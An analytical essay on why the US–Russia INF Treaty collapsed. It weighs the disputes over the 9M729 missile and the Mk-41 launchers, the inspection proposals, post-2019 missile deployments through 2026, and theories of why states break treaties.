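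The treaty's text does not support him. The ban covered missiles for delivering weapons, and Article VII allowed booster rockets for research if their stages differed from those of the banned missiles. The Hera never carried a warhead, and its motors came from a missile the treaty did not ban. Russia also suspected that some targets contained guidance parts from scrapped Pershing missiles, but the treaty let the owner keep those parts.

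Russia's complaint about armed drones was stronger than Washington acknowledged. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched ones that delivered weapons over the prohibited ranges. Read literally, that describes an armed drone such as the Reaper, which has no one on board and can fly far enough. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a drone may not count as unmanned because a pilot controls it from the ground. This reading is strained, since there is still no one in the aircraft.

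McKeon replied that drones are reusable vehicles that fly out and return. The treaty's definition of a cruise missile does not mention reuse, but other parts of the treaty were written for a weapon that flies one way. The range rule measured a cruise missile's flight from launch to "the point of impact", with the missile flying until its fuel ran out. Much of the treaty also dealt with launchers, whereas a drone takes off like an aircraft, without a separate launcher. The American reading is better, but it depends on inferring what the negotiators meant. They wrote the definition in the 1980s without armed drones in mind, and the parties never updated it.

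**Mk-41 launchers.** The Mk-41 is a set of vertical launch tubes on American warships that can fire several kinds of missile, including interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed a version of it on land in Romania, at a missile-defence site that became operational in May 2016, and planned another site in Poland. Russia said that a launcher able to fire Tomahawks became a banned cruise missile launcher once it stood on land.

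The treaty banned launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, not every launcher capable of firing one. A Tomahawk fired from a ship is not ground-launched, so the naval Mk-41's record of firing Tomahawks did not make the land version illegal. If the United States had fired a single Tomahawk from the Romanian site, however, the treaty's rule on types would have made every launcher of that type illegal.

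Washington also said that the land-based launcher shared some structural parts with the naval one but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. Russia could not check this from outside and had no guarantee that the United States would not add the missing parts later. Other treaties required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, but the INF Treaty did not. Mizin says that Washington claimed such differences existed, while the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether they did.

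Russia's Mk-41 charge is the strongest of the three, although it does not establish a violation. Acton dismisses the other two but says this one "cannot be easily dismissed". It closely resembled the American charge. Washington was asking Russia to believe that a launcher built like a Tomahawk launcher lacked the right equipment inside, while Russia was asking Washington to believe that a missile built like a long-range one carried little fuel. The American charge had more support, because Washington said it had observed the 9M729 flying farther than the treaty allowed, whereas Russia did not claim that anyone had fired a Tomahawk from Romania.

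Russia also could not use the launchers to excuse the 9M729, which it had begun testing years before the Romanian site opened. Since the treaty ended, the United States has built launchers derived from the Mk-41 that can fire Tomahawks from land, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. This shows that Russia's worry about the design was realistic, but not that the Romanian launchers could fire Tomahawks.

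### Withdrawal

On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, which his administration had called a pillar of international security ten months earlier. He cited Russia's violation and the growing intermediate-range missile arsenal of China, which had never been a party. John Bolton, the national security adviser, delivered the message in Moscow three days later. Trump's objection to China undercut the promise in the December 2017 plan, because even full Russian compliance would not have resolved it.

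NATO members led by Germany pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo in Brussels to give diplomacy a last chance, and in return agreed to declare Russia in material breach, according to *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. On 4 December Pompeo announced that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance. He said the United States would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles in the meantime.

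The United States suspended the treaty, citing its finding of material breach, and at the same time began to leave under the treaty's withdrawal clause. Suspension freed it from the ban immediately, whereas withdrawal alone would have left it bound for another six months. Pompeo's 60 days were fewer than the three months that the Vienna Convention normally requires, although the United States has never ratified that convention.

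Putin said the next day that Russia did not want the treaty destroyed but would build such missiles if the United States did. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, warned foreign military attachés that Russia could target American missile sites on allied territory.

American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, the Russians offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach the prohibited range. In exchange, the United States would show that it could not convert the launchers in Romania to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and said Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms-control official, explained that inspecting the missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel". The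 Russians were willing to go on talking, but Thompson said there were no plans for another meeting.

At a display on 23 January, Russia showed the launcher and an empty canister. American and other NATO officials stayed away and called it a publicity exercise. Germany had some sympathy for further diplomacy, but its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that month that Russia should verifiably destroy the missile.

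The White House announced on 1 February 2019 that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed. The next day the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal, and Putin suspended Russia's participation. In June NATO's defence ministers again urged Russia to comply. It did not, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### What an inspection could have settled

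Thompson was right about the event of 23 January. Nobody can determine a missile's range from an empty canister, and a short demonstration flight would have shown only that the missile could fly a short distance. Her objection is less convincing against a proper examination, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, and inspectors can measure a fuel tank.

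The former ambassador Steven Pifer had proposed something similar in The Moscow Times. Under his proposal, American and Russian experts would use the Commission to agree on how to examine the missile, including the size of its fuel tank, while keeping parts unrelated to range hidden from view. As a precedent, the United States had shown Russian experts under New START that its B-1 bombers could carry only conventional weapons.

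Fabian Hoffmann estimates that the 9M729 could hold more than three times as much fuel as it would burn over 480 kilometres, the range that Russia claimed. Inspectors could easily have told a tank that large from one that held only enough fuel for that range, even with a rough measurement. It would have been harder to make sure that the missile they were shown was typical.

| Question | What inspectors would have needed | What they could have settled |
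|---|---|---|
| Can the 9M729 fly more than 500 km? | Its fuel tank, engine data and weight | The approximate range of the missile they examined |
| Are the deployed missiles the same? | A free choice of missiles from several units | A good deal, unless Russia hid some |
| Did the same type make the long flights from the fixed launcher? | Russian flight records to compare with American data | Nothing from the missile alone |
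| Could the launchers in Romania fire Tomahawks? | The launchers, their software and fire-control equipment | Their present state, but not later changes |

A small fuel tank would not have fully cleared Russia. If any 9M729 had flown more than 500 kilometres, the whole type was illegal, even if Russia later fitted smaller tanks. Acton's proposed bargain would have relaxed this rule. Russian inspectors would have checked that the launchers in Europe could not fire cruise missiles, and American inspectors would have checked that Russia had modified its missiles to stay within the limit. The United States had accepted a similar fiction over the RS-24, when it treated a red-painted section as a real difference between two missiles. By 2019 it was no longer willing to do this and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles.

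In the RUSI commentary, Darya Dolzikova argues that an on-site inspection in the first year after the United States raised its suspicions might have settled the dispute before either government had staked its reputation on it. Russia would also have had less time to finish and deploy the missile. The treaty had no procedure for such a visit after 2001, so the two governments would have had to negotiate one during the dispute. By December 2018 she thought this was hopeless, and she expected Russia to hide the evidence or refuse access if inspectors did come.

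Dolzikova nonetheless urged Washington to publicly propose mutual inspections. If Russia had misread the treaty, or wanted to pretend that it had, inspections would have let it back down without losing face. If Russia had obstructed them, the United States could have pointed to the obstruction. Acton noted, however, that Washington needed Romanian and Polish support before opening the launchers, and Mizin expected the Pentagon to object.

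Russia had itself turned down an American offer in 2007 to let it inspect a planned missile-defence radar in the Czech Republic. Public accounts of the Geneva meeting do not record whether the Americans asked to open a missile or to choose one themselves, so it is impossible to tell whether Russia offered more than the empty canister it displayed eight days later.

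## Missiles and treaties since 2019

### A Tomahawk on a trailer

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a launcher on San Nicolas Island, California. Willett's *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF* reports that the US Navy ran the test with a Pentagon development office. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres, farther than any ground-launched American cruise missile had in 25 years. The launcher's exact configuration mattered because it was an Mk-41, the model Russia had complained about at the American missile-defence site in Romania.

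The Pentagon's announcement described the launcher only as a "ground mobile launcher". The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday’s US Missile Launch, Explained* cited an analyst who observed from the video that the Pentagon appeared to have simply bolted a naval launcher to a semi-trailer. The launchers in Romania belong to a fixed installation called Aegis Ashore. According to Marine Corps Times' *Pentagon tests first land-based cruise missile in a post-INF treaty world* (2019), Pentagon spokesman Lieutenant Colonel Robert Carver confirmed that the test had used an Mk-41 launcher but said the system differed from Aegis Ashore, which he said could not fire a Tomahawk.

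Putin nevertheless said that "the fact of the violation is evident and impossible to dispute" (Reif and Bugos, 2019, *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test*). Legally he was wrong, because the treaty no longer existed, and while it did, nobody had fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 on land. Had the treaty been in force, the test would have violated it, since the exception for naval missiles covered only fixed launchers. The test might also have made the Romanian launchers illegal, depending on whether they were of the same type as the one on the trailer, which the treaty had no test for deciding.

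The short interval made some people suspect that the United States had secretly developed the weapon while the treaty was in force. FAS thought it had not, because putting an existing missile in an existing launcher is easy engineering, and American officials had announced the planned test in March. This is a good defence of the Pentagon, but it also supports part of the Russian complaint. If engineers could convert a ship's launcher for use on land so easily, the main safeguard in Romania was that the site lacked the software and equipment to fire such missiles, and Russia had no right to inspect the site to confirm this.

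In December 2019 the Pentagon tested a ground-launched ballistic missile. Reif considered it more significant than the Tomahawk test because such a missile, with a range of 3,000 to 4,000 kilometres, could quickly strike deep inside Russia or China, according to AlterNet's *Arms expert warns of 'unnecessary escalation' as U.S. tests previously banned missile* (2019). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the test proof that Washington had wrecked the treaty.

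### Russia's moratorium and its offers of inspection

In September 2019 Putin responded to the August test by saying that Russia would build intermediate-range missiles but would not deploy them in any region until American ones appeared there. He wrote to NATO governments inviting them to do the same. NATO's spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, said this was "not a credible offer" unless Russia verifiably destroyed the 9M729. The United States had told its allies that Russia already had four battalions equipped with it.

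Russia maintained that the 9M729 could not fly 500 kilometres, so by its own interpretation the promise did not cover the missile that had caused the dispute.

On 26 October 2020, Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO kept similar missiles out of Europe, though he still insisted that the missile had been legal (Putin 2020, *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation*). He also proposed that Russia be allowed to check the Aegis Ashore sites for banned missiles, and that NATO be allowed to check for 9M729s at Russian bases in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

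Under this plan, nobody would have had to agree on the missile's range. Inspectors would only have had to confirm that the missile was absent, which is much easier than measuring a fuel tank. But because the checks would not have established its range, they could not have shown whether Russia had broken the treaty.

The plan's main weakness was that its promise covered all of European Russia while its inspections covered only Kaliningrad. *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, pointed out this gap. The institute put the 9M729's range at 2,000 to 2,350 kilometres, enough to reach American bases in Germany from the Russian mainland. Russia could also move missiles back from beyond the Urals in a crisis. The institute thought talks would be worth considering only if inspections covered all of European Russia. It expected even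 those inspections to be very complicated, because Russia might be able to fire the missile from more than one kind of launcher.

In December 2021, as its troops gathered around Ukraine, Russia again proposed limits on the types of missile the INF Treaty had banned. Neither Russia nor the United States would deploy them outside its own territory, or anywhere inside it from which they could hit the other country. This would have kept these American missiles out of Europe and Asia.

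The American reply of 26 January 2022 went further than Washington had gone in 2019. It offered talks on limiting these missiles and their launchers. It also offered to show that there were no Tomahawks at the sites in Romania and Poland if Russia opened two ground-launched missile bases chosen by the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022). Letting the United States choose the bases addressed the weakness in Putin's offer, which allowed NATO to inspect only sites where Russia had agreed in advance that there would be no missiles. The American offer still depended on the consent of Romania and Poland.

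By early 2022 the United States and Russia had each proposed some form of the exchange of visits that might have helped three or four years earlier, but the missiles had become a side issue. Russia also demanded that NATO admit no new members, which the alliance refused, and in February Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States then broke off its talks with Russia on strategic stability.

### American launchers in Asia and Europe

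The best-known American weapon made possible by the treaty's end is Typhon, an army system that fires Tomahawk and SM-6 missiles from a launcher derived from the Mk-41. A battery has four launchers, each holding four missiles. The INF Treaty would have banned Typhon because its Tomahawks can fly about 1,600 kilometres.

The US Army took Typhon to the Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there. In October 2026 Major General Bernard Harrington said it had stayed for more than 30 consecutive months at the request of the Philippine armed forces (Defense Daily, *Lockheed Martin Typhon Passes Two and a Half Years in Philippine Inventory*). In February 2026 the Associated Press reported that the United States would send more missile launchers to the Philippines (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*).

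Typhon first went to Japan for an exercise in September 2025, left that November and returned in 2026. Russia sent Japan a protest note on 3 September, the Russian newspaper Vzglyad reported, and China also objected. Japan's defence minister called the deployment purely temporary. *US Typhon turns Okinawa into missile outpost*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited Japanese reports that the system would be stored on Okinawa from mid-October with no date for its removal. The article accused the United States of using exercises to establish a lasting presence, a hostile charge but one that fits what happened in the Philippines.

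Deployments in Europe have been smaller. In September 2023 the US Navy took the Mk-70, a version of the Mk-41 in a shipping container, to the Danish island of Bornholm. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that the United States would begin periodic deployments of long-range missiles to Germany in 2026. A year later the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that Washington was reviewing the plan and that Germany might buy its own Typhons. Volny's *MRC Typhon*, a Czech article from September 2026, reports that Washington cancelled the deployment and that Germany decided in summer 2026 to buy both the launchers and Tomahawks.

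In *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024), the Russian scholar Alexander Chekov argues that the 9M729 was only the official reason for the American withdrawal and that the main reason was China. Later deployments give his argument some support, since the longest has been in the Philippines and the German one seems to have fallen through. He also notes that the new missiles' ranges are too short for bases on American soil. Even from Guam, the longest-range of them would barely reach the Chinese coast. But where the United States sent missiles in 2024 is weak evidence of why it decided in 2018 to leave the treaty, and an American interest in countering China does not make the charge against Russia false.

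### The Precision Strike Missile

The US Army originally designed its Precision Strike Missile for a maximum range of 499 kilometres, one kilometre under the INF limit. In October 2021 it tested the missile beyond that distance, and Chekov gives the planned range as 1,000 kilometres.

Under the treaty, a ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in a test, so a single flight of 500 kilometres would have been enough to ban the whole type. The flight would also have affected HIMARS, the truck from which the army fires both this missile and short-range rockets. Russia's Foreign Ministry argued in 2025 that all HIMARS trucks would therefore have been illegal. This is a fair reading of the type rule, though the treaty had ended more than two years before the test.

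The old limit would also be hard to restore because an observer who sees a HIMARS can no longer tell from the truck alone whether its missiles have a range above or below 500 kilometres. The army has also made a point of moving these trucks around. In April 2026 it flew one to Itbayat, a Philippine island about 160 kilometres from Taiwan, according to Military Times' *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (2026).

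### The end of the moratorium and the Oreshnik

On 4 August 2025 Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it. TASS quoted the ministry's complaint that the West was moving towards the "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and Asia. The ministry cited Typhon in the Philippines and Australia, the container on Bornholm and the Precision Strike Missile.

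The American deployments gave Russia real grounds for ending a promise that had always been conditional, but Russia was already well on the way to having such missiles itself. ABC News' *Putin calls for resuming production of intermediate missiles* reported that in June 2024 Putin called for production to begin and said that Russia had made none since 2019. Five months later Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine. Its development must have started before June, because nobody designs and builds such a missile from scratch in five months. Putin may have meant only that mass production had not begun, and his moratorium had never covered development. On 1 August 2025, three days before the ministry's statement, he announced that serial production of the Oreshnik had started. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, expected to host the missile in 2026.

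Sources in Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, report further Russian missiles in the range that the treaty banned. In August 2026 Militarnyi's *Russia Used the 9M723-2 Iskander-1000 Missile Against Kyiv for the First Time* (2026) described an upgraded version of the army's Iskander ballistic missile. The next month Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia planned to test a new ballistic missile with a range of 800 kilometres (Heins, 2026, *Russia plans to test new ballistic missile with 800-kilometer range*).

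### The 9M729 in Ukraine

The war has also produced the only public evidence about the 9M729 that does not depend on American intelligence. Reuters gathered most of it in a report that The Straits Times published as *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. Some of this evidence is better sourced than the rest.

| Evidence | Who reported it | Outside check |
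|---|---|---|
| 2 launches in 2022 and 23 from August to October 2025 | Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, and unnamed sources | None reported |
| Flight of more than 1,200 km on 5 October 2025 | Ukraine's General Prosecutor's Office, in writing | None reported |
| At least 4 launches on 17 February 2026 | One Ukrainian law enforcement source | None reported |
| Debris with the marking 9M729 | Three Ukrainian law enforcement sources, who supplied photographs | Jeffrey Lewis and analysts at Janes examined the images |

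The missile of 5 October hit a house in the village of Lapaiivka, near Lviv, and killed five people, according to the prosecutors. The debris in the photographs came from four regions of western Ukraine. Lewis, the analyst who had identified the missile by name in 2015, said that the fragments "really do appear to show the 9M729", because of their markings and their resemblance to related cruise missiles. Janes, a defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely that they came from the 9M729. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, although one of its reporters saw another stamped fragment in person. Russia's Defence Ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

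The debris is good evidence that Russia is firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. The prosecutors are the only source for the distance flown, and they would have needed to know the launch point, which can't be determined from debris. The debris was found in western regions, far from Russia, which partly supports their figure.

If the 1,200-kilometre figure is right, the missile flew two and a half times as far as the maximum range of 480 kilometres that Russia gave in 2019. Such a flight is physically plausible. On Fabian Hoffmann's assumptions about the engine and speed, it would take an hour and a half and burn about 300 litres of fuel, less than the roughly 433 litres he had estimated the missile could hold.

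Even so, a flight in 2025 cannot prove what the United States alleged about the years before 2015. Russia was free to change the missile after August 2019 and could have fitted a larger fuel tank without renaming it. The flight also does not show whether Russia once tested the same missile from a fixed launcher and then from a truck, which was the core of the American case. The fragments might provide better evidence. If one of them bore a production date before August 2019 and came from a missile that had flown more than 500 kilometres, Russia's 2019 account could be true only if it had refitted an old missile. One fragment carries the serial number 0274, but a serial number alone does not give a date.

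The innocent explanation is possible but requires a good deal of coincidence. Russia would have had to tell the truth in January 2019 about the missile's short range, then redesign it to have roughly the range Washington had alleged, and keep the same designation. It is simpler to suppose that the missile had that range all along. The flight therefore makes the American charge considerably more likely to be true, but it does not show how Russia carried out the tests.

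Lewis was surprised that Russia had used the missile, since Ukraine's allies can study the wreckage. He suggested that Russia might be short of other advanced cruise missiles. The 2025 launches began the same month Russia dropped its moratorium, so a political motive is also possible.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, well before the treaty's limits expired. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine the next year got in the way of restarting inspections, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, but his government said it would keep to the numerical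 limits.

From then on the two countries relied on their own intelligence, as they had under the INF Treaty after 2001. The loss of inspections mattered more this time, because only inspectors could count the warheads on a missile.

New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it got no reply, while the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says President Trump turned the offer down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new kind of arms control that included China. China has refused to join, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

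Moscow has its own condition for future talks. In October 2026 Peskov said they could not ignore British and French nuclear weapons, according to VietNamNet, which cited the Russian state broadcaster RT. The Soviet Union made the same demand in the INF talks until Gorbachev dropped it. The demand would be harder to meet now, because France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

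Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association called this "useful but woefully insufficient", noting that the three countries, with Britain and France, had held such a dialogue since 2010 without concrete results on disarmament. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said there was no basis yet for early three-way talks on nuclear disarmament (RT, 2026).

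A narrower agreement may be closer. Shortly before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict the use of artificial intelligence in their nuclear arsenals. Neither such a commitment nor a dialogue on nuclear risks would necessarily cover the missiles that the INF Treaty banned. The United States describes all its new ground-launched missiles as conventional, while the 9M729 and the Oreshnik can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

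## Why the INF Treaty failed

The INF Treaty failed because Russia developed a missile that the treaty banned and carried on after the United States first confronted it in May 2013, and because the United States chose in 2018 to leave the treaty instead of staying in it or settling the dispute. Analysts have offered four main explanations, and each fits some of these decisions better than others.

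### Russia wanted the missile

According to the US government, Russia wanted the 9M729 and expected to keep it hidden while the treaty continued to bind the United States. There is good evidence that Russia wanted such a missile. Ryan (2017) explains in *After the INF Treaty* that Russian leaders began to suggest leaving the INF Treaty soon after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, mainly because they thought their forces in Europe had fallen behind the West's.

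Missiles were also spreading near Russia's borders. *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019) cites an American intelligence report from 1999 that listed five countries working on intermediate-range ballistic missiles, of which only China had deployed any. The paper counts six countries that had such missiles in service by 2017. The 1999 report left out American allies such as Israel, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the trend is clearly upward.

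Russian critics also had an older complaint. Chekov points out that the treaty did not cover sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the United States led. In January 1991 the United States had 350 nuclear Tomahawks at sea, against 146 comparable Soviet missiles. In October 2017 Putin called the treaty in effect "unilateral disarmament" by the Soviet Union. He said Russia might have been tempted to break the treaty if it still had no missiles at sea or in the air, but that it now had them. This was a weak defence, because Russia first fired its long-range naval missiles in combat in 2015, about a decade after it began work on the 9M729.

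The claim about secrecy explains less. Russia clearly hoped to avoid detection, since it split its flight tests in a way that disguised the missile and denied until late 2017 that the missile existed. But a government that cheats only because it expects to escape notice should stop once someone notices, and Russia went on to finish the tests and deploy the missile.

Anderson and Nelson suggest that Russia turned to cheating after its 2007 proposal to extend the ban to other countries failed. But Daniel Coats, the US intelligence chief, said development began in the mid-2000s, before the proposal, although the first flight tests, and so the first violation, came after it. Russia may have decided to test a missile it was already designing partly because the proposal failed.

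The missile's purpose is also uncertain. *European Security and the Future of the INF Treaty* (Meier, 2018) describes several theories. The US government thought Russia wanted to use the missile to threaten limited nuclear strikes and so force an opponent to back down. Some thought Russia had ordered it with Asia in mind, and others saw no clear strategic purpose. An American general told Congress in 2017 that the deployed missiles mainly threatened Europe. This weakens the Asian theory but doesn't rule it out, because a government can build a missile for one region and then send it to another.

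### Washington wanted to match China

Chekov argues that the United States left the treaty mainly because of China, partly on the basis of what American officials said. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told senators that the treaty was "problematic" because it limited the American response to Chinese missiles. His successor, Philip Davidson, complained in 2018 that it put the United States at an unfair disadvantage. That year John Bolton, the national security adviser, said Washington would reconsider its withdrawal only if both Russia and China eliminated their missiles in the banned range.

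Other American officers disagreed. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified in March 2017 that the United States could meet all its military needs within the treaty, though ground-based missiles would give it more flexibility. Chekov treats this flexibility as the real motive for the withdrawal, but most generals would say that any extra weapon adds flexibility. Even after the treaty ended, the head of the US Air Force's long-range strike forces called the army's plans for such missiles a "stupid idea".

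Concern about China also cannot explain why the dispute began. The Obama administration, which made the finding against Russia in 2014, wanted more arms control, and Podvig and Woolf report that some of its officials knew Congress and the public would not support any new agreement while the INF dispute continued. An administration that wanted to leave the treaty would not have needed to accuse Russia, because it could have given six months' notice, as the Bush administration did with the ABM Treaty.

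The explanation based on China fits 2018 much better. By then the Trump administration had reasons to leave the treaty that Russia could not remove, which made a compromise over the 9M729 less attractive. Whether the United States would have left if Russia had complied is unknown, but Selva's testimony suggests that American military leaders were not pressing to leave in 2017.

### The treaty could not adapt

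Anderson and Nelson place much of the blame on the treaty's design. Unlike most arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow, the ban had no end date, though its inspections did. The treaty also had no regular review, like the one that parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold every five years, and no procedure for considering how new weapons affected the ban.

Podvig and Woolf add that the treaty's verification measures suited the missiles of the 1980s, and that its exception for naval missiles invited the kind of dispute that followed.

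These flaws explain how Russia could hide its violation and why the United States found it hard to prove, but they explain less well why Russia wanted to break the treaty or why nobody repaired it. Either government could have called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission to discuss improvements, but neither did between 2003 and 2016. Under START, the two governments had stretched a strict rule to accommodate Russia's RS-24 missile because both wanted to avoid a quarrel.

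It is also hard to think of an amendment that would have satisfied Russia. A proposal to extend the ban to all countries had already failed to win support. Letting Russia keep missiles in Asia would have worried NATO, because Russia could have driven or flown them west. Anderson and Nelson concede that Russian resentment of the agreements made around the end of the Cold War would probably have endangered the treaty whatever its merits.

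### Neither government wanted it enough

Podvig and Woolf conclude that by the end neither side was in a position to defend the treaty or settle the dispute through talks. Russia had long expressed doubts about the treaty, and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general. This accounts for the wasted years better than the other explanations do. Russia never offered a proper examination of the missile while there was still time to negotiate one, and the Obama administration wanted Russia to admit the violation before it would discuss a remedy.

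The argument that the INF Treaty failed because its parties did not value it enough is circular if the only evidence is the collapse itself. It needs evidence from before the dispute. Russia's defence minister asked about leaving the treaty in 2005, and Putin criticised it publicly in 2007. Most of the evidence for the United States dates from 2017 and 2018, after Russia had deployed the missile that violated the treaty. The explanation is therefore stronger for Russia than for the United States, whose commitment may have weakened partly because of the violation.

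### Two theories of why states break treaties

Scholars had been arguing about treaty violations in general long before the INF dispute. In *On Compliance*, the American legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states usually try to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, since there is no sensible way to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait. But they think it plausible because governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to reconsider it constantly, and most people feel bound by law.

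When a state does seem to break a treaty, they argue, one of three causes is usually at work:

- The text is ambiguous, and the state has read it in its own favour.
- The state lacks the money, skill or control over its own citizens to do what it promised.
- Social or economic change takes time, and the state has not caught up with its obligations.

The remedy is then to talk, clarify the rules and offer help, because sanctions are costly and seldom work. A treaty also needs only enough compliance to protect the interests it serves.

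Chayes and Chayes thought this applied to arms control as well. Washington had accused Moscow of many violations, and they considered all but the Krasnoyarsk radar open to reasonable dispute. That was too generous to Moscow even when they wrote it, because President Yeltsin had admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme the year before.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states do mostly comply, but that this shows little. They gave the example of a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut. An official might conclude that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the orchestra has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose treaties they expect to keep. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it changes what states would otherwise have done.

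Treaties that require large changes in behaviour tempt states to cheat and so need stronger penalties. One study modelled two countries cutting tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation could sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The study also cites the naval treaty that the major powers signed in Washington after the First World War, under which Japan built the battleship *Yamato* 95% heavier than announced. Neither vague wording nor lack of means can explain that violation. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits the study with showing that fear of punishment helped some US–Soviet arms treaties to work, although the treaties contained no formal penalties.

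The INF case supports Downs and colleagues more than Chayes and Chayes, though not completely. Lack of capacity is irrelevant, since any government can refrain from testing a missile. Ambiguity played some part. Russian lawyers may have persuaded themselves that the long flights were naval tests, much as the Pentagon in the 1980s judged its own missile-defence experiments by classified rules. But if Coats described the tests correctly, ambiguity does not excuse them, because Russia arranged them to conceal one missile's capabilities.

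Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that states sometimes break treaties deliberately, especially when the circumstances behind the original bargain have changed, which describes Russia's position well. The INF case also did not fairly test their practical advice, which was to take a suspected violation to the treaty's own commission first and make a formal accusation only if that failed. The United States made its accusation in 2014 and did not call the commission until 2016.

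Downs and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the INF Treaty. It looked like a deep agreement that worked without penalties, but they suspected it was shallower than it seemed, because the Soviet Union that would have kept the missiles no longer existed. Their idea of depth, meaning how much a treaty makes states change what they would otherwise do, helps explain why the treaty later failed. In the early 1990s Russia had little use for the banned missiles, so complying required little sacrifice. By 2007 it wanted them, which made the treaty deeper, but nobody had added a stronger penalty for violating it.

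### What would have deterred Russia

For Downs and colleagues, a penalty works only if it costs the violator at least as much as it gained. The violator must also expect detection. A state that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore break a treaty when

benefit > probability of detection × loss that follows

This formula assumes that the state keeps the benefit even after others detect the violation, as Russia kept the 9M729. Suppose the benefit is worth 10 and the loss would be 30. The state then gains by cheating if the chance of detection is below one in three. At 50%, the expected loss is 15, which is enough to deter it. If the loss is only 8, the state gains by cheating even when detection is certain, so better satellites and more inspectors would not deter it.

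Detection was slow but worked in the INF case. The penalties, however, were weak. For more than four years after the first confrontation, Russia faced mostly complaints, and the export restrictions the United States imposed in December 2017 applied to two design bureaus. By then Russia had finished and deployed the missile, so the delay also let it keep the benefit of the violation.

Withdrawal, the heaviest response, had a different defect. It also freed Russia from the ban, which made it a weak punishment if Russia wanted to leave the treaty too. Suppose that new American missiles would harm Russia by 20 units, but that the freedom to build its own missiles openly was worth 12. Russia's net loss would be 8, too little to deter a violation worth 10.

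The numbers are invented, and Russia may have seen the matter differently. Coats believed that Moscow wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty, and Putin's later offers to keep American missiles out of Europe suggest that he did fear them. If so, Russia's loss from an American withdrawal could have been 30. But Russia may have doubted that Washington would ever act. If it saw only a one-in-four chance that the United States would leave, its expected loss was 7.5 even with detection certain, and cheating was still worthwhile. Russia's behaviour is consistent with either fear of the missiles or doubt that Washington would act.

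A better penalty would have put pressure on Russia while keeping it bound by the treaty's missile ban. Meier suggested that NATO bring more American bombers, warships and submarines with conventional cruise missiles to Europe, all of which the treaty allowed. These deployments might have frightened Russia less than land-based missiles, and it might have ignored them, but the United States could have begun them years before it was ready to give up the treaty.

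### Whether longer inspections would have helped

Anderson and Nelson argue that inspections should last as long as the ban they check, perhaps with fewer visits once the parties have destroyed their weapons. Continued inspections would have raised the chance of detecting a violation, but not the loss Russia would suffer if caught. If Russia feared a loss of 30, raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% would have doubled its expected loss to 15 and made cheating not worth the risk. If it feared a loss of only 8, more inspections would not have deterred it.

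The kind of inspection matters as much as how long it lasted, since the original inspections left out cruise missile factories and undeclared sites.

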